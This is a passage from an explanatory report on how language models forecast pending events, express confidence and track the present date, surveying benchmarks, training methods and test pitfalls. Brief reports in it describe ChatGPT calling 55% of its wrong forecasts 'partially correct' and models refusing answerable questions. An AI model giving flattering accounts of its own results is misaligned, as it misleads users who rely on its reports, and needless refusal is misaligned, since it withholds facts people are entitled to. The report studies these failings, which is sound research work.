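The figures for the other four models are doubtful. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". Judging by the published counts, these four often gave their confidence in their own answer instead. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 recorded numbers is below 50%. If it wrote "no" and then "95" to mean 95% sure of "no", the scoring would have treated this as a 95% forecast of "yes". When the outcome was "no", that forecast would have scored 0.90 instead of a nearly perfect 0.0025.

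It is safer to compare how confident the models were in their answers with how often those answers were right.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five were still overconfident, though much less than the reported calibration errors imply. They weren't much more accurate than answering "no" every time, which would have been right on 60% of the questions. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but this is doubtful too, because it rests largely on GPT-5.2's reported error of 0.40.

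In a larger test in September 2026, Li, Li and Cong gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, again without search (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*). On the roughly 1,500 questions that closed after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). The larger of two Qwen2.5 models scored about the same as the base rate, and the smaller one scored worse.

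The base rate is harder to beat than it sounds, because it uses the actual share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. The Claude models did beat it, but only by a small margin, and newer versions did no better than older ones. Some questions closed before Sonnet 4.6's January 2026 cutoff, so it may have seen a few of the answers, but it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

To see what kept the scores from being better, Li and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

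Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is highest when half of them come out "yes". In the ten-question example, calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

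For Claude Opus, the calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms gave 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The calibration term corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points, which isn't bad. But its resolution was only about a sixth of the 0.215 that a forecaster who always knew the outcome would have had. Its probabilities were roughly right on average but did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't. The Claude models also made very similar errors on the later questions, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have helped much.

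The newest of these models came out in early 2026, and the best models available in December may forecast better from memory. Still, a model without search should treat its forecast of a pending event as a modest improvement on the base rate.

### What search adds

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models with web search forecast all 104 matches of the men's World Cup, about a day before each kick-off. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Each gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes.

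The models scored between 0.471 and 0.483, and the betting market scored 0.469. Assigning each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for three possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. The four models agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities were close to the market's.

One of those matches was Norway against Brazil. Coinbase sent an alert announcing the result before the game had started. All four models made Brazil the favourites. One gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%, and it scored 1.005 after Norway won. That is a bad score, but it doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because an outcome with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

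These models were underconfident, unlike those in Nel's test. Their favourites won more often than their probabilities implied. But favourites in general did unusually well in this tournament, so the market looked underconfident too.

A model can have a good forecast and still use it poorly. Claude cited the betting odds in every forecast it made, but it placed 58% of its virtual bets against the market's favourite and lost 18% of the money it staked.

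*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures more directly how much current information helps. Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, analysed ForecastBench, a continuing test whose questions come partly from prediction markets. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same market questions with and without a recent market price. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 50 points. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by just copying the price.

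### Models and the best human forecasters

Specialised systems do much better than those basic models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who forecast with exceptional accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes its own search queries, filters the results by date and relevance, and combines forecasts from several models.

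Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute is comparing human forecasts from a single round in 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

In Dominus, participants could see a market price for each market question, and 442 of 527 entries did worse than that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

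In the newest comparison, people and AI systems forecast in the same season, so it doesn't rely on the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs these contests with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

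That result is about the best bots. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents are now close to human performance, a year after he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

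The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but a chatbot answering from memory may forecast barely better than the base rate would. For a pending event, a model with search should look for a market price, bookmaker's odds or a recent poll, and give the date of the figure it uses. It should depart from that figure only for a reason it can state.

### Asking a model how sure it is

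A model may also misstate how confident it should be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, even though the models answered slightly more questions correctly.

The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points. When the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, the confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, though only one option could be right.

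The questions in this study were about known facts, not forecasts. But an election has the same structure, with several candidates and one winner. A model that first writes "A will win" and then estimates its confidence is likely to overstate A's chances. It would do better to estimate every candidate's chances first and check that they add up to 100%. Another remedy, suggested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask how likely the answer is to be right. This reduced the overconfidence without further training.

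### "Likely" and "70%"

Many people find words such as "likely" easier to follow than percentages, but they disagree about what the words mean. A model that uses these words also has to choose the right one.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this with nine models, most of them small. They gave each model 100 estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood. For each one, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

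The study uses "calibration" in its own sense, scoring a model well if its stronger phrases go with higher numbers and it uses the whole range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases also matched the probability ranges that experts attach to them, with an average error of 8 points. Most of the other models did much worse. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were.

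The low certainty scores exaggerate the problem. Even in the least certain cases, nearly all of the 100 estimates were within about 14 points of the median, so "completely uncertain" was never a sensible choice. A model that avoided it still scored lower for not using every phrase. When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

GPT-5.4's results suggest that a strong model can choose a suitable word for a probability, but the user still has to interpret that word. The model should therefore usually give a number too, as in "likely, about 70%". A round number is enough, because "71.3%" implies a precision that none of the forecasting results support. Li and colleagues warn that people already trust numerical forecasts more than they should, especially in finance and policy.

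A number also makes it harder to reinterpret a forecast afterwards. A forecast like "A has a good chance" can look partially correct after almost any result. When Ding and colleagues gave the models the final scores and asked them to assess their own forecasts, ChatGPT described 55% of its wrong picks as "partially correct".

### The cost of hedging everything

If a model added "this may have changed" to every answer, it would avoid premature closure, but the warning wouldn't help users tell which answers are out of date, and most people would soon stop reading it. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are out of date. If all 100 carry the warning, a user who takes it seriously has to check every answer to find the 10. If only 20 carry it, including 9 of the outdated ones, the user checks 20 and misses one.

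Hedging a settled fact is also a forecasting error. If a model is right 99% of the time about a certain kind of fact but states each one with 70% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.094. Stating them with 99% confidence would lower it to 0.010. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks a confident correct answer above a hedged correct one.

Claude Fable 5.1's training text covers Portugal's election, so the model should say plainly that Seguro won. "Seguro appears to have won, although this may have changed" has the right name but makes a finished election sound open. "Seguro is president" needs a date, because he could leave office after the model's cutoff. In general, a model should hedge statements about how things are now and state a past result plainly if its training text covers it well.

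A general instruction to be more cautious could also make a model treat settled dates and results as uncertain, much as Ma and Miyao's prompt about interruptions led models to reject valid inferences. An instruction to check whether the outcome was final by the present date is more likely to change only the answers that need it.

### When to decline to forecast

Some forecasts are so unreliable that giving a number would mislead. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. An example of a conditional question is "If the Democrats win, how will that affect the chance of a stock market crash?" The people Alexander spoke to expect the systems to improve gradually.

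People and machines are also bad at forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) within the year, and AI then solved one. One such surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

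A poor forecasting record is a better reason to give a wide range and mention the record than to refuse, because a user who gets no forecast will rely on their own guess, which may well be worse. If the model says "forecasters have usually been too slow about this", the user at least knows which way to adjust.

The stronger reasons to decline are about harm. Stating the probability that a named person is guilty while the jury is still out can damage that person whatever the verdict. Stating the chance that a private individual will die or divorce can also harm them, whatever happens. A chatbot that gives millions of voters the same election forecast might persuade some of them that voting is pointless, so a company could reasonably decide that its chatbot should not offer its own election forecasts.

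Such a rule should cover only the forecast. The model can still explain that voting ends on Sunday, report the latest poll results with their dates, and point to the official results page. It should say that it is declining to forecast, not claim that nothing is known. If it keeps giving a stock refusal after the result is out, it withholds a fact without preventing any harm.

### Putting a date on the answer

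An "as of" date should be the date of the evidence. If a model's information ends in June and it has no search tool, it can't support the claim "As of today, there is no verdict," even if it has today's date. It can say "As of June, there was no verdict."

While an outcome is disputed, a model should also attribute each claim of victory and name the body with the authority to settle the dispute. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round on 6 December, after officials had counted the votes. A model that checked only whether election day had passed would have treated the result as final.

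Here are sentences for four situations. Apart from the football match, the events are invented.

| Situation | What the model could say |
|---|---|
| Planned | "As of the morning of 5 July 2026, Norway and Brazil haven't played yet. Brazil are the favourites, and I'd give Norway about a 20% chance of winning in normal time." |
| Ongoing | "As of 14 October 2026, the trial is in its third week. The prosecution has finished presenting its case, and there is no verdict." |
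| Probably decided | "As of December 2025, when my information ends, A was the favourite, with about a 70% chance. The vote was due in September 2026 and has probably taken place, but I don't have the result." |
| Disputed | "As of 9 p.m. on 18 October 2026, both candidates say they have won. The electoral commission has counted 92% of the votes and hasn't declared a winner." |

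## How could a sense of the present be trained?

A system prompt can give a model the date and rules for using it, but only if somebody writes one. Training could make the right behaviour the default, and developers can try this at every stage of building a model.

### Writing the year into the training text

Undated articles from different years have LeBron James playing for both the Cavaliers and the Lakers, so a model trained on them may end up with low confidence in either team. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) tries a simple remedy, putting a label such as "year: 2014" in front of every training example.

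The researchers started from T5, a Google model, and trained it further on about a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. The model had to fill in hidden names and dates. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without labels, and nine others on a single year each.

Their test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, the correct answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how well the words of each answer match the correct one.

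| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 |

None of the models correctly recalled facts that had changed after the training period. The labelled model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it carried unchanged facts forward more reliably. It was also better at distinguishing between past years. It named David Cameron when asked who led the British government in 2011, while the unlabelled model named Theresa May.

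The more useful result for pending events is that Dhingra and colleagues' labelled model lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before than in facts that hadn't, as they moved the label from 2019 towards 2029. A model that behaved this way would hedge about who manages a football club but not about which city is a country's capital. In a separate check of just 86 questions, the labelled model stayed fairly confident about the locations of things that never move, such as the Space Needle, but only until the label reached about 2022.

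Labels also reduced the training needed to update the model. When half of the new training examples came from 2019 and half from earlier years, the labelled model needed 10,000 extra steps to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it kept its older knowledge.

The labels give the year of publication, so a model trained on them could learn to mistake a page's date for the event's date. For example, a 2018 article about an election due in 2019 gets "year: 2018". A year is also too coarse to show whether a vote due in September has happened by October. The gains were small, though they grew with model size, from none in the smallest model to about two points in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

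### Reading the web in date order

Developers normally shuffle their training text, so a page from 2024 may come before one from 2020. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 6-billion-parameter model on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the same amount of shuffled text from 2020 to 2024.

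Both models did about equally well on general tests. On multiple-choice questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a basketball team, the shuffled model's accuracy for 2024 fell almost to chance (about 25%), although its text covered that year. The ordered model scored 38.6%. Part of its lead may come from the 2025 crawls, which also discuss 2024 and were not in the shuffled model's text. But versions of the ordered model saved after each year of crawls each did best on the year just before their text ended, so the order seems to matter too.

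Training in date order therefore brings the effective cutoff closer to the stated one, but the model loses some older knowledge. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover that knowledge by averaging the weights of the yearly versions, which lowered accuracy for every year from 2018 to 2025. Mixing 2020 pages back in at the end slightly improved accuracy on older facts but reduced it on newer ones.

Date order may also teach a model to ignore dates. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on records of 25,000 invented people whose jobs and studies changed between 2000 and 2024. They measured how much the year helps to predict a fact:

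benefit of the year = lowest possible loss without the year − lowest possible loss with it,

where loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. In date order, the benefit was close to zero. Neighbouring records of the same person nearly always give the same employer, so a model can predict the employer well without looking at the year. It then does badly on questions about earlier years. Shuffling puts a person's 2005 job near their 2020 job, and the year becomes the only way to tell which is right.

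Models trained in date order learned new facts in 27% to 58% fewer steps. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept only those from 2021 to 2024 in order, the model answered well about both past and current facts and still took 16% to 44% fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one. Real web text is much messier than a thousand tidy records per person, so the size of these savings may not carry over.

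A stricter approach trains separate models on text from different periods. *TiMoE* (2025) trains six models on two years of text each and combines their predictions, leaving out any model whose text is later than the year in the question. *SciTBERT* (2026) goes further and trains a new model from scratch for every year from 2013 to 2025, much as *DatedGPT* does. Separating the periods stops later facts from leaking into answers about the past, but it doesn't help when the present date is later than all the training text, because there is no later model to leave out.

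### Fine-tuning on many different dates

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a date line, but when van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with a single year, the model's verbs hardly changed.

Zhao and Zhu's measure suggests that if every training conversation has the same date, the model can learn to write good answers without using the date, because it gives no information about which answer is right. A better training set would pair the same question with many dates and change the answer to match. It's unknown whether this would also shift the tense-implied year, since van Adrichem and colleagues used only one date.

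The dates should cover the period in which people will use the model. Conversations typically take place a year or more after the cutoff, and some models stay in service for over two years, so dates that stop six months after the cutoff would leave out most real use. Some training conversations should have no date, so that the model is also trained to estimate one.

Suppose a model's text ends in December 2025, and the last report on an invented bridge says it is under construction and due to open on 12 September 2026. Suppose also that half of comparable bridges open by the planned date, 80% within six months of it and 95% within two years. The user asks, "Has the bridge opened?"

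| Date in the prompt | Chance that it's open | Answer to train on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | Almost none | "No. Crews were still building it in December, and it's due to open on 12 September." |
| 13 September 2026 | 50% | "It was due to open yesterday, but I can't tell whether it did. Bridges like this often open late." |
| 12 March 2027 | 80% | "Probably. It was due to open last September, but I have no report of the opening." |
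| 12 September 2028 | 95% | "Almost certainly. It was due to open two years ago, though my information ends before then." |

The verb changes from "is due" to "was due" as soon as the planned date passes, but the hedge weakens gradually. A model that learned only the change of verb would report the opening as fact on 13 September and be wrong half the time.

Even if the developer knows by 2028 that the bridge opened on, say, 3 October 2026, that date doesn't belong in these answers, because the model can't know it. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Set the Clock* that training a model on answers it doesn't know can encourage it to make things up. For their experiments, they chose questions the model could already get right at least some of the time.

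These four examples alone would teach a model to hedge whenever a prompt includes a date, so the set also needs examples with definite answers. "When did work on the bridge begin?" should get the same plain answer under all four dates. In another example, a search result from October 2026 reports the opening, and the right answer is "Yes" with the date. A third could include a report that the opening has been delayed until 2029, which makes "No" the right answer even in September 2028.

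### Answering from a chosen year

*Set the Clock* addresses a narrower problem, which is that a model often gives an old answer even when its training data contains a newer one. The largest Llama 2 model was trained on text up to September 2022, yet its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with their correct 2022 answers, without mentioning the year anywhere. On new questions, its F1 score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9.

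The model seems to have learned to use its newest knowledge, because training on answers from random years didn't have this effect. But adding the year and a few examples to the prompt got almost the same score, 27.4. Fine-tuning is more convenient, since users don't have to write "as of 2022" in every question, but the year it teaches goes out of date, so in 2024 the model would still have answered as if it were 2022.

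Their other version is a better pattern for changing facts. For each question, the researchers looked for the latest year whose answer the model knew, and trained it to begin its answer with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year" followed by that year. This version scored a little lower on 2022 answers, at 25.7, but more of its answers had been right at some point. The opening also shows users how old the evidence is, if the model picks the right year.

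A developer can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined worked examples of reasoning with reinforcement learning that takes account of whether the model should have answered. This improved the rate at which the model recognised unanswerable questions about time by 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on that measure, so a developer also has to track refusals of answerable questions.

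### Rewarding good forecasts

The percentages in the bridge example came from an assumption, which reinforcement learning can replace with real outcomes. The model reads a question about an event after its cutoff and gives a probability, and the training program scores that probability against what happened.

What the model learns depends on how its forecasts are scored. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One option is to reward the model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.9 if the event happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Another is the logarithmic score, a penalty equal to −log of that probability. The table gives the average result for four forecasts, using natural logarithms.

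| Forecast | Simple reward (higher is better) | Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 1.39 |

The simple reward keeps rising, so it teaches the model to answer 100% whenever it thinks an event is more likely than not. With the logarithmic penalty, the honest forecast does best, as it does with the Brier score. If the real chance is q and the forecast is p, the average penalty is

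−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its slope is zero when q ÷ p = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p), which is true only when p = q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

A proper score can't correct for a biased set of questions. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions asking whether a minister will leave office within two years, and starts training three months later. Ten ministers have left, so ten questions have the answer "yes". The other 90 are still open, and if the developer drops them, the model learns from a set in which every minister leaves. That would train premature closure directly. The developer should use only questions whose deadlines have passed. This favours questions with short deadlines, because developers usually release a model within months of its cutoff.

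Forecasting questions are also all unresolved when the model answers them. A model trained only on them might start giving probabilities even for elections whose results were in its training text. One remedy would be to score the model separately on "Has the vote taken place by this date?" and "Will A win?".

### Correcting the forecast afterwards

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a calibrator from a small, one-billion-parameter model. It takes a question and another model's forecast, then produces a corrected probability and a measure of how uncertain that probability is.

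The calibrator describes the chance of the event with beta distributions, which are curves over all the values from 0 to 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α ÷ (α + β). The average is 60% with parameters 30 and 20 or with 3 and 2, but the typical spread is about 7 points for the first pair and 20 for the second. A single outcome can't show which curve is right, so Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator on human forecasts from Metaculus and on price movements on Polymarket, where disagreement suggests a wider curve.

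They compared it with two models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on questions generated from news articles. OpenForecaster-8B started from Qwen3-8B, and Future-as-a-label-32B from Qwen3-32B. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.258 |
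| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibrator | 0.137 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 |

Reinforcement learning helped both models on the first set of questions. But on Kalshi, the larger model did worse than it had before the training, and slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Its reward was the logarithmic score, which is a proper score, but that didn't guarantee good probabilities on a different mix of questions. The calibrator had trained on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, which gave it an advantage in the first column, but it was also ahead on Kalshi.

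The calibrator adds less information about individual events than these scores suggest. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.125, but a standard formula that adjusts every forecast the same way scored 0.129. A version given only the question, without Claude's forecast, scored 0.140. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning how often certain kinds of questions resolve to "yes". The average human forecast scored 0.061, though people could presumably follow the news while the questions were open.

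A developer can attach a calibrator to any model, even one whose weights are secret, without risking the model's other abilities. But the calibrator changes only the number in a forecast. If the model writes "A won" about a vote still to come, the calibrator has no forecast to correct, and its input doesn't include the present date.

### Preparing a model for its own future

Some errors about the present come from a model's wrong assumptions about its own situation. Gemini 3 treated genuine search results as simulated because their dates were later than its training text. In an online discussion of that behaviour, one commenter suggested training models to expect that their knowledge will one day be months out of date and that search results will then be surprising.

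This would put into the weights what Anthropic now puts into its prompts, so it would also work for developers who forget to write a prompt. The training text could explain how long models stay in service and why a later date is normal. It would also need examples of false reports, or the model might learn to accept any report with a recent date.

A developer preparing a model in 2026 has to invent conversations dated 2028, and these can't contain real news from that year. The model could learn to treat a late date as a sign of an artificial exercise, which is the suspicion the training was meant to remove. Real search results from the months between the cutoff and release would help, since they are genuine material with late dates.

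The same commenter proposed training several versions of this lesson for different periods and applying a new one each month. Each version would be a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the rest. The proposal is untested. The closest tested idea may be the "time vectors" of Nylund and colleagues (2024), described in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026). They fine-tuned models on text from different periods and found that the weights changed in similar ways for neighbouring periods, so blending the changes from two periods gave a model suited to the time in between.

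A monthly update would have to reach beyond the last training text, with nothing later to blend with. It might still change a model's verbs, as weight editing did, though a date line mostly didn't. But the developer would have to test the model again every month, and companies that keep one version because its behaviour doesn't change would lose that stability. Anyone running a downloaded copy would also have to install each update, and a copy last updated in March would keep behaving as if it were March.

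## How should a model's sense of the present be tested?

A developer who trains a model to handle dates needs to check that the training worked and that fixing one error didn't make another worse. Existing tests cover parts of this. According to *TIME* (2026), earlier research mostly treats time as content, such as dated facts and the order of events, and much less of it concerns when the conversation itself takes place.

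### Questions with a fixed present

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,640 questions about who holds a post or which club an athlete plays for, with the facts fixed at 31 December 2024. Many of the prompts give 1 January 2025, 1 October 2050 or a past date as today's date.

In one task, the prompt asks who held a post on a past date and includes a passage about someone who took the post later. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 comes with a passage about Donald Trump's win in 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72% without a passage to 57% with one, and the accuracy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fell from 48% to 10%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the passages, GPT-4o gave the later name 40% of the time instead of 15%, so it had been using the dates to some extent.

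The correct answer to the 2050 questions is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2%. This is an easy case, because hardly anyone who held a post in 2024 will still hold it in 2050. The test has no dates between January 2025 and 2050, so it doesn't test newer models on the year or two after their training cutoff, when people mostly use them.

The January 2025 questions require an answer that is only a name. A model with an earlier cutoff, such as GPT-4o, therefore can't give the most useful answer, which is a name with the date of the model's information. None of the questions is about a pending event.

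### Knowing when not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main measure is how often a model abstains on these questions. A warning about the knowledge cutoff counts as abstaining, even if the model also gives an approximate answer.

More accurate models didn't always abstain more often on unanswerable questions. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 78% accuracy on answerable questions and abstained on 66% of the unanswerable ones. A version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length averaged 81% accuracy but abstained on only 46%. These averages cover many subjects besides time, but on the questions about recent changes, the more accurate models also tended to abstain less.

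To find questions on which a model should abstain, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated question set, and chose the questions whose answers had changed. But a model whose training text ends in October can't know which answers changed. Suppose one prime minister resigned in November and another stayed. The model should give both names with the same warning that the answer may be out of date, yet the test would count the warning as correct for the first and overcautious for the second.

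The comparison also starts too late for models with earlier cutoffs. If someone new took a post in spring 2024 and held it for the rest of the year, the test treats the question as answerable even for GPT-4o, whose cutoff came before the change. It would be better to label each question separately for each model, based on that model's cutoff.

### Varying the passage or the date

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to this. Each model answers 3,629 questions about dated events, first without help, to test its existing knowledge, and then with a passage that supports the right answer, supports a false one, or leaves the question open. This measures two opposite errors, accepting false reports and failing to use true ones.

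When given a false passage, GPT-5.1 repeated its answer for 43% of events before the model's cutoff and 92% of events after it. Prompting the model to check the passage but treat it as the main source raised the rate for events before the cutoff to 75%. For those same events, the prompt also cut accuracy with true passages from 92% to 62%, mostly because the model stopped answering. An instruction to verify information can therefore make a model accept more false passages and answer fewer questions correctly when the passage is true.

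The 92% isn't necessarily a fault, because the passages have no named source and a model with no prior information about an event can't distinguish a well-written false report from a true one. An answer could include "according to this report", but the prompts require a bare answer. They also leave out the present date, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would treat the same report differently in another month.

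Some 2026 studies do vary the date, but for other purposes. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, tested models with years that were either stated or implied by verb tense. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) put each day of 2024 into the system prompts of nine open-weight models and asked questions whose answers don't depend on time. The gap between a model's best and worst days averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and nearly 8 points on school mathematics.

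Gaps between the best and worst dates look larger than the typical effect, because the extremes of 366 results will differ somewhat even if the dates act as random noise. No date was consistently better, but a test of temporal awareness still needs to allow for this noise. GPT-5.1 also had access to the date when the researchers left its system prompt empty, so a tester who wants a "no date" condition should first check for a hidden date.

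### Live questions and replays

Live tests use events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) uses football, which has dozens of new matches a week. No model can have memorised the results, but developers have to wait for them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the alternative of saving web pages from before an event and replaying them later, so the tester can score an answer immediately.

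Both kinds measure forecasting, and the question usually makes it clear that the event is still to come. If someone asks for the chance that Norway will beat Brazil, the model doesn't have to work out whether the teams have already played. A model could do well on such questions and still name a winner when someone asks "How did Norway do against Brazil?" before the match has been played.

### Three ways to get a misleading score

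Paleka and colleagues describe three further problems with replays and other tests on past events. Each can make a model appear to forecast something it could have remembered, read or deduced.

The first is relying on a stated cutoff. Suppose a tester gives GPT-4o the date 1 December 2023 and expects its training data not to include Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that November, just after its stated cutoff. If the model gives the day of the meeting, the tester may count the answer as a good forecast or a lucky guess when it came from the training data.

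A model may be unable to answer questions about an event even if it happened before the model's cutoff. In Lai and Huang's first step, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered only 749 of 1,825 questions from before its cutoff. Testing each model on the events is better than relying on their dates, but one attempt may not be enough. GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi changed with the cutoff stated in its prompt, so a tester should try several versions of the line that states it.

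The second problem is that a search limited to earlier dates can still return later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with past Metaculus questions, using Google's date filter to limit results to pages from before each question opened. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023.

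Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the 393 questions. For DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The effect would be smaller across all questions, since many had no page that revealed the answer.

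Leaks cause another problem in a test of the present date. If the prompt gives the date as 12 November 2021 but a search result mentions a launch in December 2023, the model has good reason to think the prompt is wrong. The test would count that correct inference as an error.

A search engine ranks even old pages using today's knowledge, so removing pages with late information isn't enough. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no such strong association until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A replay therefore needs an old or very simple ranking method as well as old pages.

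The third problem is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a real forecasting question. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so a tester in 2025 who uses only questions with known answers can include this one only if the answer is "no." A model that knows when the test takes place can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

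Paleka and colleagues found that the answer could be inferred in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test. When testing a model on pending events, it also helps to include some that are still undecided, because otherwise the model can score well by assuming that everything it is asked about is over.

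### Invented events and ageing tests

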